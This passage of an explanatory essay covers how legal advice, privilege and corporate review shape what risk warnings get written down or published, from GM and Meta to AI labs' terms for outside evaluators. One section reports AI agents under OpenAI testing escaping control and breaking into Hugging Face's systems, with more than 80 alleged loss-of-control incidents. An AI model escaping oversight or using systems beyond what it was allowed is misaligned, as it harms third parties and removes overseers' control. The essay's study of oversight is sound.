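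The supervisors failed mostly at assessing the problems and deciding what to do, since the warnings reached people with the power to act, who did not act on them. If the staff accounts of pressure are accurate, there was also some suppression, because people who expect their superiors to drop a case may not bring it. The Fed now requires examination teams to send senior officials a monthly report on unresolved concerns, according to Yeni Şafak's *Fed vice chair blames 'culture of risk aversion' for SVB collapse*. This should help where middle managers are withholding bad news. It would have helped less in this case, because senior officials received the memo of December 2022 and the Board of Governors was briefed in February 2023. Neither the memo nor the briefing required anyone to decide by a particular date whether to make the bank raise cash.

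## How legal advice shapes what is written down

In the dispute between SVB Financial Trust and the FDIC, the judge found that Silicon Valley Bank's officers had bought more long-dated bonds knowing that this would take the bank further over its own risk limits. A bank that had never measured the risk would have left less evidence of what its officers knew. Company lawyers understand this, and their advice about what to put in writing can determine whether a warning reaches the people who need it.

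### Why a written warning is expensive

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, including emails, chats and drafts, through a process called discovery. A company that harms its customers may owe them compensation. If it knew about the danger and did nothing, it may also owe punitive damages, which courts award as punishment. A written warning is the easiest way to prove what the company knew.

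Suppose that the company with the AI assistant sees a 5% chance of losing a lawsuit over stolen inboxes. It would owe $20 million in compensation. If the plaintiffs also found an email in which the tester reported the 15% figure, and nobody had acted on it, the jury would add $80 million. On average, the email costs the company

0.05 × $80 million = $4 million

The company can avoid this cost by fixing the problem, because a warning that led to a repair helps the defence. But suppose the repair costs $10 million, and the company expects to pay only $5 million in damages if it leaves the assistant as it is, even with the email as evidence. Discouraging people from writing such emails costs almost nothing. So punitive damages give companies a reason to heed warnings, but also a reason to have fewer of them in writing.

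Lawyers may advise employees to choose neutral words, talk instead of writing, or send sensitive matters to the legal department. This can be good advice, but vague words may mislead a busy executive, and a conversation leaves no record for a colleague who joins the project later.

### What privilege covers

Legal privilege is the right to withhold communications from courts and investigators if they were made to obtain legal advice. The leading case on how it applies to companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug company, learned that a foreign subsidiary was making questionable payments to government officials. Its general counsel sent managers abroad a questionnaire about the payments, and the tax authorities later demanded the answers. A lower court had limited privilege to the senior people who could act on a lawyer's advice. The Supreme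 Court rejected that limit because junior employees often have the information the lawyer needs, and it let Upjohn withhold the answers.

Privilege protects communications but not the facts in them. The tester's message to a company lawyer may be privileged, but a plaintiff's lawyer can still ask the tester under oath about the six of 40 attacks that worked, even if the tester has since left and signed a non-disparagement agreement. A spreadsheet of test results doesn't become privileged just because somebody emails it to a lawyer.

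Litigants sometimes read too much into this. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who cited the line about facts when she sought the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint. A litigant's right to the facts doesn't extend to a lawyer's notes about them. The distinction also helps outsiders less than it seems to, because if the only written account of the 40 attacks is in a message to a lawyer, the plaintiffs may never suspect that anyone ran them, and so never ask.

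Clients lose attorney-client privilege if they use a lawyer's help to do wrong. To invoke this crime-fraud exception in courts in the District of Columbia, the other side must show probable cause to believe that the client consulted the lawyer for help with a crime or fraud, and that somebody misused the advice. Some courts extend the exception to other serious misconduct, such as destroying evidence.

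A judge can read the disputed documents in private before deciding whether the exception applies. In a copyright suit that authors brought against Meta over its AI models, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the bar for private review "relatively low" in the *Order on Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of the Magistrate Judge*. Proving the exception is harder, and the plaintiffs failed to do so after a private review in September 2025, according to the same court's *Discovery Order*.

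### General Motors and the word "stall"

General Motors (GM) took more than a decade to recall 2.6 million small cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and disabled the power steering, anti-lock brakes and airbags. In 2014 GM blamed the fault for 13 deaths.

GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out what had gone wrong. He interviewed 230 employees and reviewed 41 million documents, according to Michigan Public (2014). The pages of Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) are marked "Privileged and Confidential", but the privilege belongs to GM, which chose to release the report.

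A 2008 GM training presentation recommended that staff write "issue", "condition" or "matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". It also warned, reasonably, against phrases such as "rolling sarcophagus". But US law uses the word "defect" to define when a carmaker must recall a car for safety reasons, so an engineer who can't write it will find it hard to ask for a recall.

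A draft of a service bulletin about the switch warned that the cars could "stall". The version GM sent to dealers and the federal safety regulator in December 2005 did not contain the word, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). A mechanic whose customer complained of stalling would have had less reason to connect the complaint to the bulletin.

An honest belief partly excuses GM's employees. According to a Center for Auto Safety (2014) letter that quotes the report, they generally didn't consider a stall on the road a safety problem, because the driver could still steer to the side. They didn't realise that the airbags would be off. But they avoided the word "stall" because the regulator might take it more seriously than they did, and so they made a decision that belonged to the regulator.

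Some employees also told Valukas that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. Such a belief can spread without anyone giving an order, just like beliefs about what happens to troublemakers.

Privilege is supposed to make up for some of this by giving people one place where they can be blunt, but it did not at GM. The company's lawyers had heard that GM could be liable for punitive damages over the ignition switch but failed to heed the warnings, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014). Valukas concluded that top executives knew few details. He blamed ignorance and delay rather than a deliberate cover-up, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. His law firm, Jenner & Block, was GM's outside counsel, which is a reason for some caution about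 his clearing of top executives.

### "Communicate with Care"

In court, Google has had to defend copying lawyers into ordinary emails and letting chats be deleted automatically. The cases were about competition rather than safety, but employees discuss both over the same email and chat systems.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2022) alleged that for almost a decade Google had trained employees to protect sensitive business emails from disclosure by adding a lawyer, a privilege label and a generic request for advice. Google called the training "Communicate with Care". The department said the lawyer often never replied. Amit Mehta, the judge in the case about Google's search business, thought the practice was "eyebrow raising" but probably not punishable, according to ABA Journal's *Google's 'privileged' email labeling, said to prevent lawsuit disclosure, was 'eyebrow raising'*. In 2024 Leonie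 Brinkema, the judge in the advertising case, called Google's conduct a "clear abuse of privilege", according to PYMNTS's *Judge Accuses Google of 'Clear Abuse' in Antitrust Case* (2024).

From 2008 Google also deleted employees' chats after 24 hours unless somebody switched the history on. Companies may normally delete old messages, but once they expect a lawsuit they must keep whatever is relevant to it. Google let individual employees decide whether to save their chats, even after telling them to preserve evidence. Benjamin Edelman, a critic of the company, writes in *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations* that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, once asked in a chat whether the group could change its setting to "history off". According to Legal Dive, Google replied that it takes its duty to preserve documents seriously and teaches employees about privilege.

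In a case about Google's app store, Judge James Donato found an "intentional failure to preserve relevant evidence" (quoted in Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*) and let the jury assume that the lost chats would have hurt Google. According to the ABA Journal, Mehta imposed no penalty for the deletions because he could rule against Google without the chats and sanctions would not "move the needle". His decision is understandable in a single case, but it makes deletion look worth the risk. The judge may see no need for a penalty if enough evidence survives to prove the case, and otherwise the other side will struggle to show what it lost.

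### Meta's research on teenagers

In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had shaped or blocked research on harm to children, especially in virtual reality. Meta denied this. The following month, a judge ruled on a related dispute in the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta over teenagers' mental health.

The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes four internal documents that Meta had handed over and then demanded back as privileged. In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth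 concerned a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. The documents dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced federal lawsuits over the same subject.

Judge Yvonne Williams rejected the District's first two arguments, that Meta had described the documents too poorly to claim privilege and had given up the privilege through public statements. But she applied the crime-fraud exception. Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" material to reduce the company's liability, and she found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed this advice in order to obscure that liability. She noted in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had in fact done so. Meta said that these were routine discussions and that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to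 block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

In January 2026, Williams refused to reconsider, and two courts in California reached the opposite result on the same four documents. Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge, agreed that advice to destroy evidence would not be privileged but found that nobody had destroyed any. Researchers had discussed changing the study proposal but had not done so. They had changed the slides, but the earlier versions survived. Kang ordered Meta to produce those versions so that the plaintiffs could make the comparison themselves, and warned that his ruling depended on the earlier versions existing. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes his reasoning at length.

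Meta then asked the District of Columbia's highest court to overturn Williams's order, and lost on 16 July 2026. The court said it would step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). So her ruling stands, but the higher court has not said it was right.

The California rulings are easier to defend as law, because the exception exists to protect the courts, and a court that has both versions of a slide has lost no evidence. But a lawful edit can still suppress a finding. The executive who saw only the edited slide in 2023 is not helped if a plaintiff finds the original three years later.

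A trial in Oakland in August 2026 showed how an employee saw such an edit, apparently to the same presentation. Francesco Fogu, a design director at Instagram, had figures showing that content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders had an audience two and a half times larger among teenagers than among adults. A company lawyer told the team to remove the figures to "limit" Instagram head Adam Mosseri's "exposure to this information". The Los Angeles Times' *What Meta's $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media* (2026) reproduces a chat in which Fogu wrote, "At this point I feel we are purposefully omitting stats". He added that the figures could change the outcome of the discussion.

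Mosseri testified that this was "news to me" and that he was not encouraging his team to hide anything. Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* also reports some evidence in Meta's favour. Fogu was eventually allowed to give the figures aloud, the slides linked to reports that contained them, and he said the presentation led to Instagram's special accounts for teenagers. Fogu seems to have communicated the finding, but in a form that makes it hard to show afterwards who heard it.

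During the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, which is not privileged even when it concerns risk. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports her example of a lawyer who has a researcher turn report "A" into report "A1". She said the researcher can generally testify about what was in "A", even if the lawyer's message is privileged. She was discussing Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who says the company's lawyers pushed him to change his findings, though she doubted that his work on virtual reality was relevant to the case.

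Days later, Meta settled with 29 states for $17.1 billion, according to Atkins (2026) in *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. It admitted no wrongdoing, and the dispute over privilege continued in the remaining lawsuits. In September a judge ordered Meta to look again at 300 documents it had withheld, after the plaintiffs complained of a "culture of privilege abuse". Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* describes one of their examples, Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", lawyers' shorthand for privileged documents. By October Meta had agreed to let an independent reviewer check potentially thousands more documents, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master*.

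### In defence of the lawyers

Without privilege, Upjohn's general counsel might never have sent the questionnaire. A company that expects its opponents to read everything its investigators write has a strong reason not to investigate, and if it doesn't, the bribes or the faulty switch may go undiscovered.

Lawyers are also right that careless sentences mislead juries. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, two business groups supporting Meta, gives the example of an employee who writes "this is negligence" in their notes. The employee is probably not a lawyer and may only be annoyed, but years later a jury may read the note as a confession. Jurors are also subject to hindsight bias, and they seldom see the alarming emails that proved wrong. The groups add that if courts weaken privilege, companies may censor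 themselves more and seek less legal advice.

That last argument is a good reason to keep the crime-fraud exception narrow. But the groups defend Meta's lawyers by describing something milder than what the documents show. They write about flagging imprecise language and about employees who present speculation as the company's conclusion, and the documents' reference to an audience two and a half times larger fits neither description.

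### Correcting a claim or removing it

An edit corrects a claim if the new sentence fits the evidence better and still gives readers the information they need to make a decision. It removes the claim if readers can no longer tell that there is a decision to make. When it is unclear which has happened, a useful test is whether the editor would make the same change to a document that no court could see.

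Suppose the tester writes: "Our safety test is worthless, and launching now would be negligent." A lawyer changes this to: "Six of 40 new attacks worked, so the 0.4% figure probably understates the risk and does not justify a launch." The lawyer's version is more accurate. The old test had some value, since it showed that the assistant resists familiar attacks, and whether a launch would be negligent is for a court to decide. The change would be worth making even if nobody ever sued. The new sentence is also more likely to stop the launch, because it gives the board a worrying number.

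Now suppose the tester wrote the second sentence from the start, and the lawyer changes it to "Further testing has identified opportunities to broaden our coverage of attacks." Every word is true, but the tester's claim is gone. A board member can't tell whether the new attacks work one time in 1,000 or one time in seven, or that anyone thinks the launch should wait. The lawyer could not point to an error in the original, and could object only because of who might read it.

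GM's bulletin fails the same test, because the cars did stall. Instagram's slides also fail it, though less badly, since readers could still follow a link to the figures. It is harder to judge an edit that changes "probably invalidates" to "may overstate". The edit is a correction if the editor knows something about the 40 attacks that the tester doesn't, but it removes information if the editor just prefers the new wording. The simplest way to find out is to show the tester the new wording before it goes to the board, and to keep the old wording on file.

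## Who decides what is published about AI risks

When researchers want to publish a paper about harm their employer's products might do, lawyers, research managers and press officers may want changes. This matters in AI because the companies that build the models employ many of the people who study the models' dangers, and those people normally need permission to publish.

### Google's "sensitive topics"

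Google had long checked its scientists' papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets. In June 2020 it added a check for "sensitive topics". According to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), researchers were to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. Reuters found that the list also included the oil industry, China, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

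Google declined to comment, but the reporters, Dave and Dastin, quote an internal page on which the company explained that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. This concern is partly fair. Software that guesses people's politics from their faces could do harm, and the scientist who wants to build it may not be the best person to decide whether to go ahead. A study of bias in Google's services is different, because it looks for harm that may already be happening. A researcher who has to consult the press office before starting such a study may pick an easier subject, and the harm may then go undiscovered.

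In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was about systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. In their draft, the authors had raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation and political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote instead that the systems could promote accurate information and fairness. Both statements may be true, but someone who reads only the published version can't tell that the authors were worried.

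### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Reuters published its story three weeks after Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who led its AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru had written a paper about large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned that training the models uses a lot of energy, that nobody can properly check the huge collections of text used to train them for prejudice, and that their fluent output leads people to think the system understands them.

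In November 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that without an answer she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, and also cited an email to colleagues in which she had criticised its record on diversity. Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for review only a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. He also said they had ignored recent work on making the models more efficient and less biased. Other Google researchers replied that late submissions were common, and that reviewers had normally checked for confidential material rather than for missing research.

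If Dean was right about the gaps, the usual fix would have been to add the missing references. Taking Google employees' names off the paper would have left every gap in place and changed only whether readers connected the paper with Google. That remedy fits a worry about the company's reputation much better than a worry about scholarship. Google has a stronger case on the departure itself, since an employer doesn't have to accept an employee's conditions for staying, although Google could have refused them without ending the job that day.

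The paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the best known in the field, so Google did not stop people from reading its warnings. The effect on other researchers at the company is harder to measure and probably mattered more. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, saying she had broken its rules by moving documents out of the company. Google Research executives then told staff that they were working to regain trust. According to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, they were trying out a questionnaire to assess projects for risk and expected most papers to need no extra vetting. These changes should make last-minute objections rarer, but reviews could still be biased even if they become more predictable.

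### Secrecy for competitive reasons

Google's AI researchers also faced more commercial secrecy. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One employee said the company had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4. The same employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publishing it might look like retaliation.

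A person close to Google DeepMind denied that the company blocks papers about security flaws, and said it gives the makers of a flawed product time to fix it before publication. The company said its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

Customers choosing between two models need to know if one is less safe, but nobody needs a training method to avoid harm, so keeping the method from competitors for six months is not suppression. The same review process covers papers about safety and papers about training methods, and a reviewer whose job is to protect the company's lead over its rivals will see a good reason to stop either.

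In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's possible damage to the economy. The sources said this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team, according to the report's opening, reprinted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes a farewell message in which he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

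OpenAI told Wired that it had only expanded the team's scope. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that people also expect it to take responsibility for the results, because it puts AI into the world. Taking responsibility is a reasonable aim for a company but a bad rule for deciding what to publish, because a researcher can measure job losses long before anyone knows how to prevent them.

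Outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's published papers whether it has withheld unfavourable results, since every published paper could be sound. Suppose a company runs 20 studies of how its product affects jobs, and ten find benefits and ten find harm. It publishes nine of the favourable studies and three of the others. Readers see 12 honest papers, three-quarters of them favourable, although the evidence is evenly balanced. Medicine has partly solved this problem with public registers, where researchers list a trial before it starts. If AI companies did the same, readers would at least know that eight studies were missing.

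### When to hold work back

Some research on AI risks is dangerous to publish in full, as is the text of the tester's six attacks. For instance, a study of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain instructions for making one.

Computer security researchers have dealt for decades with findings that could be misused, usually by delaying publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and normally publishes the details after that, even if the maker has done nothing. A deadline like this protects users for a while without letting the maker keep the flaw secret indefinitely. It works less well for information that stays dangerous, such as how to grow a pathogen. Researchers can then publish the finding without the method, but readers have to take the finding on trust.

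Deciding what to publish is harder when information is both commercially valuable and relevant to safety. If a company finds a way to develop AI faster, the public has an interest in knowing how fast, but publishing the method would help rivals speed up too. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't share all the information relevant to its safety work, and proposes to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and conclusions. How much the public learns would then depend on the terms of the company's agreement with the evaluators.

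### What evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". But as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

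Anthropic announced its terms for METR ten days later. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models). The table compares three of these arrangements, using Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

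| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour | A handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, and selected safety tests |
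| Veto | None over findings on risks, incidents or practices | OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Staff conversations | Employees can talk to METR much as they would to a colleague | Usable only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently | With researchers OpenAI has approved |
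| Saying that something is missing | METR can say so, and say whether it was justified | Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce can say if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR's six staff at Anthropic have company computers and desks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify doing so. METR's other staff can't see the team's work.

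Access at OpenAI is narrower. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months under "scoped rules of access". METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like consulting than an outside check.

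Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI answers that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. OpenAI's terms fall well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised, although both companies are doing more than the law appears to require and it is reasonable for a pilot to start with limited access.

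Anthropic can redact only what falls into categories agreed beforehand, whereas OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove "non-public information". That describes nearly everything Transluce will see, because it works inside the company in order to see such information. The two arrangements will give similar results if OpenAI uses this right sparingly, but the wording doesn't require it to.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger restriction, because many of the employees' fears described earlier concern unreleased models. Transluce can test at least one such model and will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public won't learn what it found unless OpenAI releases the model or chooses to tell them.

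OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, which is sensible while attackers could still exploit a flaw, if the delay has a firm end date. Suppose that an assessor finds in March that a safeguard doesn't work, the product goes on sale in April and the report appears in June. OpenAI would not have vetoed the report, but everyone who bought the product in April would have done so without the warning. Even at Anthropic, the right to publish will be less useful if arguments over redactions drag on. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked developers to allow timely publication and private interviews with staff.

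OpenAI's rules on conversations with assessors make it hard for an employee to pass on a worry discreetly. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee who is afraid of their manager may still decide not to talk, especially as OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers over how they handled information.

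What an employee says in a permitted conversation may still not reach the public. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that someone switched off a monitoring system for two weeks. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the records. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for formal confirmation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, since an informal remark may be wrong. But the company can quickly confirm whatever is reassuring and decline to confirm the rest, so readers should pay close attention to the number of refusals.

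The right to say that information has been left out may be the most valuable term in these agreements, because it lets readers adjust for what they can't see. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, lacked this right when they tested OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

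In a report on Anthropic, METR estimated that on well-specified tasks the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR said that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, and that Anthropic's redactions had limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admits that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and that sharing them risks "handing out a road map for others to go faster". The report came out shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, when the company had a strong reason to want good news. McCandlish said that this work was separate from METR's new embedded role, so it doesn't test the October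 terms directly, but it is still decent evidence that Anthropic will let an evaluator publish an unwelcome conclusion.

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers with different freedoms, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review. An evaluator who has to earn the right to publish has a reason to be agreeable until then, like an employee hoping for promotion.

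Both companies also choose who evaluates them, and OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff who take part. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, and METR takes none for its evaluations. The consultancy Accenture, which will evaluate Anthropic's models, has closer commercial ties to Anthropic. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

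According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The Federal Reserve's examiners could order Silicon Valley Bank to fix its faults, but they couldn't tell depositors about them. METR can tell the public, but because it can't order Anthropic to do anything, it has to rely on publication to prompt customers, investors or a government to act.

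### Disclosure after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

OpenAI published accounts of the incident and let three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in the end. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

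OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* ("Control instead of safety"), which cites Reuters. Softening a report usually means changing its tone and emphasis, so these edits look bad. But the researchers said the report kept their main conclusions. This is strong evidence, because researchers don't usually endorse a report after a company has stripped out their findings, though it doesn't show how alarming the original was.

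In November, California sued OpenAI under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state has yet to prove the allegations in its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

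California's allegation about those weeks and OpenAI's account can both be true. If OpenAI's staff missed the signs, the company had no risk finding to pass on, and its fault was poor monitoring. If somebody saw the signs and raised the alarm, OpenAI has to explain why managers carried on testing. Internal messages from June and July would probably show which happened.

California says it can't get such material. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to the state, OpenAI did tell the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That admission makes a complete cover-up less plausible. But it's impossible to tell from the count alone whether most of the incidents were trivial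 or some were as bad as the attack on Hugging Face, and California alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about the full set.

For now, the people who know most about the 80 incidents work at OpenAI, which could have good reasons for leaving details out of its public reports. Other attackers might copy the methods, and the organisations whose systems the agents entered may want privacy. These are much weaker reasons for withholding details from an attorney general, because investigators can agree to keep evidence confidential and a court can order them to. OpenAI would have a stronger objection if the evidence were legally privileged or the demand were too broad for any company to reasonably meet, and a judge can rule on both.

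## Whistleblowing: when it is justified and what it achieves

An OpenAI employee who knows what happened in those 80 incidents could tell California's attorney general. But employees have usually promised to keep their employer's information private, so whether they may or should do this is a question of ethics as well as law. Philosophers have debated it for more than forty years. More recently, economists have collected data on who speaks up, what they lose by it and whether paying them helps.

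### When an employee may go public, and when they must

The philosopher Richard De George gave the standard account, which he wrote for engineers and others who learn that their company's product is unsafe. The reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

1. Employees owe their employer some loyalty, which normally includes keeping its secrets.
2. Everyone has a duty to prevent harm to others.
3. If the harm is serious enough, that duty outweighs loyalty.
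4. Loyalty still requires employees to warn their superiors first, and then everyone else inside who could act, up to the board of directors.
5. So employees who have done this and got nowhere may go public about a serious danger.
6. Nobody has to make a huge personal sacrifice for something that is unlikely to work.
7. So employees *must* go public only if they also have documents that would convince an impartial observer, and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

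*DeGeorge's Conditions* (Lee, 2006) reproduces the conditions in De George's own words. Suppose the tester with the six successful attacks has told the head of testing and the launch board, and both have dismissed the 15% figure. De George would still send the tester to the board of directors. If the directors don't meet until after the launch, meeting this condition would let the launch go ahead and leave the customers unprotected. A later version, paraphrased by Kenyon in *Repercussions and responsibility*, is clearly better because employees need to exhaust internal procedures only as far as is reasonable and safe.

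De George also requires convincing documents only for a duty to speak, not for permission. He permits speaking out if the product will do serious harm, but whether it will is usually what people dispute. Requiring some evidence in both cases would be safer, at least enough to make a competent outsider want to investigate, such as six successes in 40 attacks.

Michael Davis, another philosopher, thinks the standard account fits real whistleblowers badly. Hardly anyone can have strong evidence in advance that going public will work, and it often doesn't, so on De George's view almost no whistleblowers had a duty to speak. The few who did had to risk their careers for strangers, which is more than bystanders are normally morally obliged to do. And some whistleblowers reveal wrongs when there is no harm left to prevent.

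Davis's test case is Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who told the Rogers Commission how managers had overruled the objections to launching Challenger. The crew had already died, so his testimony could not have prevented their deaths. Defenders of De George reply that a false official record would also have been a harm, and that meeting his conditions makes going public clearly justified, but failing to meet them doesn't always make it wrong. The second point is fair about permission to speak, because De George wrote only that employees may speak "if" they meet the conditions. It fails for the duty to speak, because he wrote that the two extra conditions for that duty "have to be fulfilled".

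Davis instead derives the duty from "complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", as quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*. In Kenyon's paraphrase, people must speak if they belong to the organisation voluntarily, learned of the wrong through their involvement in it, and believe both that their own work contributes to the wrong and that the wrong will probably continue if they keep quiet. Those beliefs must be justified and true.

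Davis's theory fits the tester well, because the 0.4% figure came from the tester's own team. If the company advertises it, the tester's work is helping to mislead customers, so Davis would say the tester has a duty to speak even if the company will launch regardless. But an accountant who comes across the same results by accident has contributed nothing to the wrong. On Davis's theory the accountant has no duty to speak, despite being able to warn the same customers, which is hard to accept. Being able to prevent serious harm and having helped to cause it are probably separate reasons to speak.

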